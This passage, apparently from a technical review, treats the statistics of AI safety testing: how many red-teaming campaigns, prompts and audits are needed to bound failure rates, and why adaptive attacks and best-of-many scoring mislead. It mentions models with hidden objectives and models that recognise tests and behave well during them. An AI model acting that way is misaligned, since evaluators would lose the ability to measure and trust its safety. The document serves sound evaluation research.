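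When success rates are similar from batch to batch, that difference is roughly the correlation between the two results. If every pair among 100 attempts at one request had a correlation of 0.13, the design effect would make them equivalent to about seven independent attempts. The loss from similar wording is probably smaller, because Tava compared only the most similar pairs. However, the comparison leaves out differences in difficulty between requests, which would add to the loss. The attacks also succeeded far more often than 1 time in 1,000, and the correlation could be quite different when success is rare. Even so, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

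### Stopping when satisfied

If attempts are independent, stopping a failure-free run early gives a weaker but still valid bound. Continuing after a failure until the results look better, however, makes false certification more likely. In the running example, one such extension raises the chance of false certification from 5 to 7.6 percent, and a further extension to 6,294 items after a second failure raises it to 9.4 percent. With an unlimited budget and a check after every item, a model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would eventually pass.

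Stopping at the first success biases the estimated rate upward. If every attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the estimate, which is one success divided by the number of attempts, averages 4.7 percent over many campaigns.

In an adaptive campaign, even stopping before any attack has succeeded can mislead, because partial answers can show the tester that an attack is close to working. A tester who stopped the 3,000-attempt campaign above after its 2,900 learning attempts would always record no successful attacks, even though the attacks were about to become dangerous.

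In the first study, Tava decided to end training after round 12, partly for budget reasons, when the latest measurements in all three runs were already below the threshold. Tava warns that stopping at that point can make the reported intervals too optimistic.

### Patching and testing again

Suppose 10 of 200 attack families work against a model. A red-teamer tries 40 families at random and finds two that work. The developer blocks both, and the red-teamer repeats the same 40. If the patch works, the second test will find no working attacks, however many of the other 160 families succeed. The test confirms the repair but doesn't measure the remaining risk, which comes from the eight working families it never tried.

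Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a similar example in which developers train a new version of a system on a benchmark without the evaluators' knowledge. The evaluators can then no longer use the benchmark to compare the two versions, even though the test is unchanged. Kaur recommends reporting how often attacks from held-out families succeed, alongside the results for known attacks.

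Updating the defender doesn't make the next round of attempts independent of the last one either. In Tava's follow-up, the advantage of attacks that resembled earlier successes was 14.1 percentage points just after an update, compared with 12.7 points when the defender had not changed. The updates were small, so a more thorough one might have reduced the advantage.

### The campaign as one trial

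Kaur concludes that a whole adaptive red-teaming campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each after seeing the previous response, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Counting each prompt as a trial multiplies the sample size by the length of the campaign, which Kaur considers the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence.

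To measure what a clean campaign is worth, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Let q1 be the probability that a campaign elicits harm if the model is unsafe, and q0 the probability if it is acceptably safe. After n independent clean campaigns, the *likelihood ratio* is

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates and starts from a 50 percent probability that the model is unsafe.

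| Procedure | q1 | q0 | Clean trials | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 prompts | 0.77 | 44% |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 campaign | 0.11 | 10% |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 3 campaigns | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 campaigns | 0.13 | 12% |
| Useless campaign | 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 50% |

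A single red-teaming campaign that discriminates between safe and unsafe models provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure provide for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. A procedure that breaks safe models as often as unsafe ones can't distinguish them, however high its success rate.

The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on q1. If the unsafe model's weakness is so obscure that the campaign would find it only 30 percent of the time (q1 = 0.3), one clean campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.78, about the same as the 520 prompts give. Kaur therefore asks testers to measure q1 on a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour.

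Such measurements are scarce and imprecise. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Even if the four teams were independent trials of one procedure, three successes would show only that q1 is at least 25 percent. With q1 at 25 percent and q0 at 10 percent, three clean campaigns would lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 50 to 37 percent, not to 0.1 percent. The same people also can't repeat the experiment once they know the answer. And a model that recognises a test and behaves well during it may be harder to expose than the control was, which would make the measured q1 too high.

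The rate q0 is even harder to measure because the tester needs a model known to be safe. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that ten attacks drew out a hidden behaviour from altered models and from controls without it at indistinguishable rates. These were fixed attacks, but the result shows that an attack can succeed often without helping to identify the unsafe model.

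### What counts as a fresh start

Kaur's condition that campaigns share no state must allow red-teamers to have some things in common, because most have read about the same published attacks, and automated attackers often start from the same model. Tava's three runs used different seeds, but the range of attacks narrowed in all three, and fictional or hypothetical framing became more common.

Attempts that share this kind of knowledge can still be independent if the tester defines the procedure narrowly enough. Runs of one attacking program with fresh random seeds, against an unchanged model, are independent trials of that program. They can bound how often that program succeeds, but not how often a different program or a skilled person would. Similarly, a random sample of red-teamers from one company can support a claim about that company's red-teamers.

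Campaigns are not independent if information passes between them. This happens if the red-teamers share notes, the second campaign starts with the first one's successful prompts, the attacking model keeps what it learned, or the developer patches the target between campaigns.

Counting a whole campaign as one trial can waste information. In the ten-family example, the tester could count ten trials if they knew the families succeed or fail independently. But evidence of that independence, like an estimate of the correlation in a fixed test set, would have to come from outside the clean campaign.

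### How many campaigns are affordable?

*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports one study in which seven expert red-teamers worked for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. If every strategy had failed, treating the strategies as independent would have given an upper bound of 0.10 percent, while treating each person's work as one campaign would have given 35 percent.

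Showing that fewer than 10 percent of campaigns succeed takes 29 campaigns with no successes, which cost about $83,000 at about $2,900 each. A limit of 1 percent takes 299 such campaigns and $850,000, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 campaigns and $8.6 million. The last limit may be stricter than necessary. A campaign success rate of 1 percent means that one in a hundred attackers with that skill and budget would succeed, which is a very different risk from harm in one out of a hundred responses.

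Automated campaigns are much cheaper than human ones, and researchers can repeat them without the attacker remembering which attacks worked before. But running one program many times can't replace testing with different attackers.

Testers often count attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system and 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older one.

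Even if the attempts were independent, this would be weak evidence of an improvement. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. What counts as a trial matters far more for an upper bound. One success in 198,000 independent attempts gives a bound of 0.0024 percent. But the successful attack took 30 hours to find, and the whole effort took 1,736 hours. If each 30-hour block were a separate campaign, there would be about 58 campaigns, and one success would give a bound of 7.9 percent.

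### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-team reports usually give an *attack success rate*, which is typically the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded. Each request may have received many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate estimates something beyond the test only if the tester states a threat model, which includes a definition of success, the distribution the harmful requests are drawn from, and the attacker's methods, access and resources.

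A clean record against one group of attackers can be accurate for that group but not hold for a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system, no paid participant found an attack that got highly detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

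Scoring the best of many attempts changes the quantity again. If each response to a request has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a paper that reported success rates of 89 percent for an attack with 392 attempts per request and 31 percent for an attack with one. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1 percent success rate per response succeeds at least once 98 percent of the time, so the comparison can't show which attack works better per attempt.

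They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported 88 percent for the best method on that model, also counting the best of about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods scored less than 60 percent. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

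Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary randomness setting. When they sent each of 50 unmodified requests to the same Llama 2 model once, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to the same type of grader. They also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. The first attack led 64 percent to 32 percent under the original rules and trailed 16 percent to 66 percent under the new ones. They caution that the formula above may not describe adaptive attacks, whose success probability changes from one attempt to the next.

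Best-of-many scoring also raises the chance that a grader's mistake is counted as a success. If a grader wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless responses as harmful and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false success. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a grader that only looked for refusal phrases marked all 50 requests as successes, while an informal manual review put the success rate at about 42 percent.

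Picking the best attack after seeing the results also inflates the measured rate. Suppose 100 prompt templates each work on 10 percent of requests, and the tester tries them all on the same 50 requests. If the templates' results are independent, the best template will appear to work on about 22 percent. Testing the chosen template on new requests removes this bias.

A best-of-many score can still support a valid binomial bound if the tester counts each request as one trial. The requests must be independent draws from a stated distribution, and the attack on each request must not use anything learned from the others. The attempts on a single request can depend on one another in any way, because together they produce one yes/no result. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests yield harmful output within 100 attempts takes 2,995 requests with no successful attacks, or 299,500 responses.

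## Which bounds remain valid when each attempt depends on earlier ones?

A red-teamer who learns during a campaign has no fixed success rate p for a binomial bound to limit. Each attempt t still has a conditional rate r_t, its chance of success given the earlier results. Nobody can know r_t when the campaign starts, because it depends on how the model answers the earlier attempts. Several of the bounds for independent items also limit the average of these conditional rates. If no attempt succeeds, showing that this average is below a given limit takes as many attempts as it would for p with independent items, at the same confidence level.

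The proofs use *martingales*. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value (Tropp, 2011, *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*). One example is the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets.

### A campaign with no successes

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and, before each attempt, bets everything at fair odds that the attack will fail. If attempt t fails, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − r_t). If it succeeds, the gambler loses everything. After n attempts without a success, the gambler's wealth is therefore

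M_n = 1 / [(1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_n)],

and after any success it is zero for good. Each bet is fair because the wealth grows by the factor 1/(1 − r_t) with probability 1 − r_t and otherwise vanishes, so its expected value doesn't change. The expected value of M_n is therefore 1, however the red-teamer chooses the attempts.

Now suppose that no attempt succeeds even though the conditional rates add up to at least n × p0. Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the gambler's wealth is then at least e^(np0). Because the expected wealth is 1, Markov's inequality gives

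Pr(no successes and r_1 + … + r_n ≥ np0) ≤ e^(−np0).

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent with a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 2,996 attempts. For a given average rate, the product of the factors (1 − r_t) is largest when all the rates are equal, so we can replace e^(−np0) with the slightly tighter bound (1 − p0)^n. This lowers the requirement to 2,995 attempts, the same as for independent items.

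Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, shows that for dependent variables between 0 and 1, the sum is exponentially unlikely to be low while the sum of their conditional expectations is high. If each conditional probability is small and their total is nearly constant, the number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution.

### Campaigns with some successes

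The Chernoff bound also holds unchanged when attempts depend on earlier ones, by the same argument. If the tester decides in advance to allow one success, 5,742 attempts are enough to show that the average conditional rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The exact binomial calculation requires only 4,742 items in that case, but its guarantee can fail when later attempts depend on earlier results. Suppose a red-teamer makes 3,742 attempts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If none succeeds, the red-teamer uses an attack that is certain to work and then 999 that are certain to fail. If at least one succeeds, the red-teamer makes another 1,000 attempts at the original rate. The conditional rates average 1 in 1,000 either way, but the campaign ends with at most one success 5.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the guarantee allows. The excess arises only because the red-teamer adjusts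 the later rates to the earlier results.

Other inequalities have versions for dependent sequences too. *Freedman's inequality*, published in 1975, is the counterpart of Bernstein's and Bennett's. Take a martingale that starts at zero, with steps no larger than R. Before each step, calculate the expected square of that step given the past, and add these up as the sequence proceeds. The running total W is the *predictable variance*. In Tropp's statement, the probability that the martingale ever reaches t while W is still at most σ² is no more than

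exp(−(t²/2) / (σ² + Rt/3)).

Tropp also proves the sharper version, exp(−(σ²/R²) × h(Rt/σ²)), where h is the function in Bennett's inequality. Here t and σ² are totals over the whole sequence. When the steps are independent, W is a fixed number, and the two formulas become Bernstein's and Bennett's.

In red-teaming, each step is r_t minus the attempt's score. Its conditional variance is r_t(1 − r_t), which the tester can't observe. This variance is never more than r_t, so we can stop counting at the first attempt where the conditional rates add up to at least np0. At that point W is at most np0 + 1/4, because the last attempt adds no more than 1/4. With R = 1, the sharper formula requires 7,949 attempts without a success, close to the 7,749 required by Bennett's inequality for independent items.

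Freedman's inequality is a poor choice for yes/no scores, for the same reason as Bennett's. It is useful for graded scores if the tester has a reliable upper bound on their conditional variance.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need independence either, as Hoeffding noted. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, describe a later version by Blackwell that limits the chance that a large deviation ever occurs during the sequence. At a sample size chosen in advance, it is as tight as the original. Dependence therefore doesn't loosen Hoeffding's bound, but the bound still requires about 1.5 million attempts.

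### What the average conditional rate measures

These bounds apply to the attempts that the red-teamer made. Such methods estimate what *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes as "the running average of the conditional means so far". This average can be very different from the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

The attacker in the earlier example spends 2,900 attempts learning, with no chance of success, and then makes 100 attempts with a 1 percent chance each. The average conditional rate over the campaign is 0.033 percent, so an upper bound of 0.1 percent on that average is correct, but the next attempt still has a 1 percent chance of success. The bound would hold even if the next attempt were certain to succeed, because the average includes only attempts already made.

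In the example with ten attack families, the first attempt in each family has a conditional rate of 5 percent. If it fails, the red-teamer can infer that the family never works, so the other nine attempts have a conditional rate of zero. In a campaign where no attempt succeeds, the 100 conditional rates add up to 0.5, an average of 0.5 percent. The upper bound of 3.0 percent is valid for this average but not for the 5 percent chance that a new family works. Repeating attacks that are certain to fail lowers both the average and the bound without making the model safer.

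The total of the conditional rates is harder to misread than their average. After a campaign with no successes, the 95 percent upper bound on the total is 3.0, whether the campaign had 100 attempts or 100,000. If many small rates add up to 3.0, a repeat of the campaign has about a 95 percent chance of producing a success. A tester who counts the campaign as a single trial with no success gets the same 95 percent upper bound on that chance. The martingale argument therefore gives no stronger evidence about the campaign as a whole, and dividing the total by the number of attempts gives a smaller figure without adding evidence.

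The conditional rates also depend on which parts of the test are random. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the attacking program follows a fixed script, each attempt's conditional rate is either 0 or 1. A campaign with no failures then shows only that every rate was 0, which is equivalent to saying that no attack worked.

Applying the bound to deployment or to another attacker therefore requires an assumption about how the attempts in the campaign relate to the new setting.

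### Stopping at any time

Martingales also solve the problem that arises when testers look at the results before deciding whether to stop. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. They cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding to collect more data. They recommend using methods that remain correct when researchers do this, rather than telling researchers not to look.

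Most of these methods rely on *Ville's inequality* (1939), which also underlies the betting method for graded scores. Under this inequality, a gambler who starts with 1, never goes into debt and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the gambler quits on reaching 20, their expected final wealth is still at most 1, because choosing when to quit can't make fair bets profitable. A gambler who reaches 20 with probability π has an expected final wealth of at least 20π, so π is at most 5 percent.

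Statisticians call the general approach *testing by betting*. The tester rejects a claim if the gambler gets rich on bets that would be unprofitable if the claim were true. Here the claim is that attacks succeed at or above the tolerated rate, and the gambler bets that they will fail.

If the tester will certify only when no attack has succeeded, being free to stop at any time requires no extra attacks, because a gambler who bets everything each time still reaches a wealth of 20 after 2,995 failed attacks. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend avoiding it, since a single successful attack permanently reduces the gambler's wealth to zero.

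A gambler who doesn't know how often attacks succeed can split the initial money into many pots, assigning each a different assumed success rate q, spread evenly between 0 and p0. A failed attack multiplies a pot by (1 − q)/(1 − p0), and a successful one multiplies it by q/p0. Pots with a low q grow fastest while attacks keep failing, and those with a higher q lose a smaller share when an attack succeeds. The tester certifies the model when the pots together reach 20.

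The table compares this method with plans that fix the number of allowed successes in advance. Each entry is the number of attempts needed to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Successes | Exact binomial (independent items only) | Chernoff | Freedman | Pots, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 7,949 | 4,512 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,742 | 9,644 | 6,851 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 7,687 | 11,248 | 8,848 |

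With the pots, the tester can check the results after every attempt, continue after a success and stop whenever the results are good enough, and the chance of false certification stays below 5 percent. When items are independent, this flexibility requires 41 to 51 percent more items than an exact plan. A model whose failure rate is constant and below the tolerated rate will eventually pass if the tester has the budget to continue.

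The last column also applies to adaptive campaigns, where it limits the average conditional rate so far. This works because each pot always uses the same q. Dividing each pot's growth factors by their expected values turns its wealth into a martingale. If the average conditional rate is at least p0, those expected values multiply to at most 1, so the wealth is never more than the martingale, and Ville's inequality applies. If the gambler changed q from one attempt to the next, a high wealth might show only that some of the rates were below p0.

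A tester can also report an upper bound after every attempt instead of waiting for a pass. These bounds form a *confidence sequence* if there is a 95 percent chance that all of them are correct. An ordinary 95 percent bound has that chance only at a single sample size. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops confidence sequences that testers can tune to be tightest near a planned sample size and still use if they continue past it.

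*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality alone covers stopping an experiment at any time, but not changing it partway through. If a red-teamer changes methods halfway, each new bet must be fair given everything that has happened, including the change. The red-teamer must also carry over the current wealth, not the highest wealth reached so far.

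### An audit that chooses its own cases

AI developers often test a system on just 10 to 50 cases, choosing new ones based on earlier results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what developers can prove with such a test. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a threshold and which makes up at least a given share of the population (5 percent in their experiments). At each step, the auditor picks a group on which the system seems to do poorly and draws a case from it at random.

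The audit tests two opposing claims at once. The claim in the model's favor is that it has no failure mode. The auditor's claim is that, from some point within a budget of m cases, every group the auditor picks will be a failure mode. Each claim has its own gambler, and the audit stops when either gambler turns a stake of 1 into 20.

Suppose the threshold is 85 percent accuracy and the first gambler bets that accuracy in the chosen groups is only 60 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.40/0.15, about 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, about 0.71. If accuracy really is 60 percent, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 16 cases. The auditor can use any method to choose the groups, because the bet makes no money on average in any group that meets the threshold.

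Zhou and colleagues improve on this by letting the gambler use earlier results to estimate how often the system fails, instead of fixing a guess in advance. They also let the gambler spread the initial money over many possible starting times, so that losses while the auditor is still learning don't use it all up.

The second claim is harder to test because the results before case m can be identical whether or not the auditor is about to find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test passes the system before case m at most 5 percent of the time, so their second gambler waits until case m to start betting.

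One experiment used 448 difficult science questions and a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. The audit could use up to 250 questions, with m set at 40. An auditor who already knew the weak area could prove with 15 to 25 questions that it existed. Among auditors who had to find it, those using both improvements detected it most often. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often missed it, and the system then passed. No method reported a failure mode when there was none.

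They also audited a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems from hospital notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. With a threshold of 83 percent, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the same combination of improvements again detected the problem most often.

Proving a failure in 20 cases is useful, but it doesn't show that 20 cases can bound a rare failure rate. The 85 percent accuracy threshold allows a 15 percent failure rate, which an ordinary run with no failures can bound with only 19 items. A weakness that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 also falls below the 5 percent minimum for a failure mode.

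Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor is sure to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists. They warn against drawing that conclusion when the auditor is weak. In a finite audit, rejecting the auditor's claim proves only that at least one group picked from case m onwards met the threshold. Suppose one case in ten comes from a group with 60 percent accuracy and the rest from groups with perfect accuracy. Accuracy across the audit is 96 percent, and the system will usually pass even though the auditor keeps returning to a real failure mode.

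### Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

Sequential methods can also save effort on ordinary benchmarks. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that evaluates one question at a time and stops when the margin of error reaches a target. It assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution. After each answer, it divides the benchmark into groups of questions with similar scores, then takes the next question from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty.

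For a margin e, they prove that a simple sequential test needs a number of questions of the order of

[ln(1/delta) + ln ln(1/e)] / e².

Checking after every question adds the double logarithm, which grows very slowly. It is only 1.9 at a margin of 0.001, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/delta) at a 5 percent allowance.

Wang and colleagues report that Cer-Eval saves 20 to 40 percent of the questions when evaluating GPT-4o on three benchmarks. On two of them, it saved 30 to 40 percent, but with a margin 1.5 times as wide as the full benchmark's. A fixed test planned for that wider margin would save 56 percent, because the number of questions required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. At the original margin, Cer-Eval saved only 5 to 10 percent. Its main advantage is that users can choose or change the target during the test.

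The method is unsuitable for rare failures. Its margin includes an allowance for the unknown variance, and that allowance stays large even when every score is zero. By the method's formula, a run with no failures would need roughly 300,000 items to bring the margin down to 0.001. The method also doesn't cover a red-teamer who writes new prompts in response to earlier answers, because the benchmark's questions exist before the test begins.

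### Testing each revision on the same items

Martingale bounds need fresh randomness at every attempt, and testing each new version of a model on the same items doesn't provide it. The developer may have adapted the new version to the items that exposed an earlier version's weaknesses. Renggli and colleagues handle this in ease.ml/ci, their system for testing model updates, by counting every model that the developer might submit.

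Suppose the developer learns only whether each version passed. The first version can't depend on the test items. The second can be one of two models, depending on whether the first passed, and the third can be one of four. Over H versions, there are

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1

possible models. This assumes that the developer's choices depend only on the starting model and the pass/fail signals. If the test has at most a delta/2^H chance of being wrong about any one of these models, it has at most a delta chance of being wrong about any of them. The developer's actual path is one branch of this tree, so the guarantee covers it.

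An exponential number of models sounds ruinous, but the error allowance enters the sample size only through a logarithm. With Hoeffding's inequality, the requirement is

n = [H × ln 2 + ln(1/delta)] / (2e²).

For 32 versions and an error allowance of 0.01 percent, this gives 6,279 items at a margin of 5 percentage points and 156,955 at a margin of 1 point. At the 5-point margin, each further version adds only about 139 items.

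The alternative is to draw a fresh test set for each version. Each set must then use an error allowance of delta/H, which requires 2,536 items for a margin of 5 points and 63,381 for 1 point. For 32 versions, the totals are about 81,000 and 2 million items respectively, about 13 times as many as when reusing one set.

Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the tester retires the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then, the developer has seen only failures, so there is only one possible history and at most H possible models. An error allowance of delta/H is therefore enough, and one set of 2,536 items can be used to test up to 32 versions at a margin of 5 points.

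This suits safety certification, where the developer revises a model until it passes. In the running example, a clean-run test that allows up to 32 tries needs 6,459 items if the tester retires the set after the first pass. If the tester keeps using the set after a pass, the test needs 25,164 items. Using a fresh set for each try would take about 207,000 items in total.

These savings disappear if the developer learns more than the verdict. If the tester also reveals the first item on which a version failed, each failure can produce as many different messages as there are items, so the number of possible models grows much faster. For five tries with retirement, the requirement rises from 4,603 items to about 46,000. Developers who want to repair a model usually need to see the harmful responses, so they would do better to learn from a separate set of prompts while the certification items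 stay secret.

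## What can safety evaluations of today's size show?

Kaur compared eight widely used safety test suites with the sizes the binomial formula requires. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so none has the 2,995 needed to bound a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The table covers five of the eight.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean run |
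|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | almost 0 | 12.2% | 0.14% |

The rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are assumptions, not measurements of any model, and the rows differ only in the number of prompts. Two of the suites don't count harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. The figures also treat the prompts as independent, although similar prompts make a run with no failures more likely.

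Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound a failure rate below 1 in 100, so they are large enough to test for fairly common failures. A run with no failures bounds the rate at about 1 in 174 on AdvBench and about 1 in 701 on the SafetyBench subset. The suites are much less useful for comparing models. If safety training halves a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of detecting the improvement is 15 percent with 250 prompts per model, 23 percent with 520 and 59 percent with 2,100.

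Developers rarely publish enough for readers to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine model reports and system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the nine documents described how the trials depended on one another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

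### Upper bounds and evidence

A clean run of any length gives a valid upper bound. Ten prompts without a failure show that the rate is below 26 percent, which is true but seldom useful. To measure how far a result should change someone's opinion, Kaur uses the same likelihood ratio as for red-teaming campaigns. If an unsafe model fails at rate p and an acceptable one at a fraction r of that rate, the ratio after n clean prompts is

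[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. The result that shifts them furthest towards safety is no failures on as many prompts as the budget allows.

Setting the ratio equal to a threshold τ (tau) and solving for n gives

n = ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)).

The next table shows the number of clean prompts required when the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

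| Shift in the odds towards safety | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The same formula gives the lowest failure rate at which a test of a given size can reach the threshold. If the tester can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants to shift the odds at least twofold, that rate is about 1 in 72,000. At lower rates, even a run of all 100,000 prompts with no failures shifts the odds less than twofold, and Kaur argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

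For example, a run on AdvBench with no failures puts an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate, whatever the tester believed beforehand. If the tester initially thinks the model is equally likely to fail 1 time in 10,000 or 1 time in 20,000, the same run lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 percent to 49.3 percent.

This boundary depends on which two rates the tester compares. If the acceptable model never fails (r = 0) and τ is 0.05, the formula gives the familiar 2,995 prompts for an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. If the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, the formula gives 5,987. The number of prompts needed grows without limit as the two rates approach each other.

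Kaur also reports that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 percent, a clean run shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 14. A single failure also shifts them towards safety, by a factor of 7, because an unsafe model would fail about five times. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 1.3, and a single failure shifts them towards danger by a factor of 1.5.

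A stricter grading rule that counts borderline responses as failures can make a type of harm testable with today's number of items, because borderline responses are more common than seriously harmful ones. A run with no failures is then good evidence that borderline responses are rare. To support a claim about serious harm, an evaluator must also assume how much rarer it is than borderline responses.

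### Deriving the threshold from costs

Kaur derives the threshold τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

Pr(unsafe) × cost of wrong release ≤ Pr(safe) × cost of needless delay.

Dividing both sides by Pr(safe) and by the cost of wrong release shows that the odds of the model being unsafe must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than

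τ = 1 / (L × O).

A regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts with even odds, needs τ = 0.01. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, this requires 9,204 clean prompts.

The number of prompts required depends heavily on the prior. If the regulator starts with a 10 percent probability that the model is unsafe, 4,813 prompts are enough. At 1 percent, only 21 are needed, because the odds are already almost low enough for release. A developer who is confident in a model could therefore justify almost no testing, whereas the 5 percent limit on false certification requires 2,995 prompts regardless of the prior.

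A high value of L is also hard to justify when the two rates differ only by a factor of two. If harm is proportional to the failure rate, the "safe" model causes half as much harm as the unsafe one, but the calculation counts that harm as zero. The method makes more sense when the acceptable model is far safer than the unsafe one.

### False alarms

A developer who generates prompts and grades responses automatically could run ten million prompts, which would move Kaur's boundary to about 1 in 7 million. People can't grade that many, so a model would have to, and its mistakes would matter more than the sample size.

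Until now, p has been the rate at which the grader marks responses as harmful. From here on, let p be the rate of responses that really are harmful, and call the share that the grader marks the *flag rate*. The grader's *sensitivity*, a, is the probability that it flags a harmful response. Its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Then

flag rate = a × p + f × (1 − p).

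Suppose the grader catches every harmful response but also flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. If a model's true harmful-output rate is 1 in 100,000, its flag rate is 0.00101, compared with 0.00100 for a model that never produces harm. In 100,000 responses from the first model, the tester would see about 100 false alarms and one real failure. To distinguish the two models by flag rate alone with 80 percent power, the tester would need about 62 million responses, even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly.

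With this grader, a safe model would also usually fail an ordinary certification test. Even if the model never produces harm, the grader would flag at least one of the 2,995 items 95 percent of the time.

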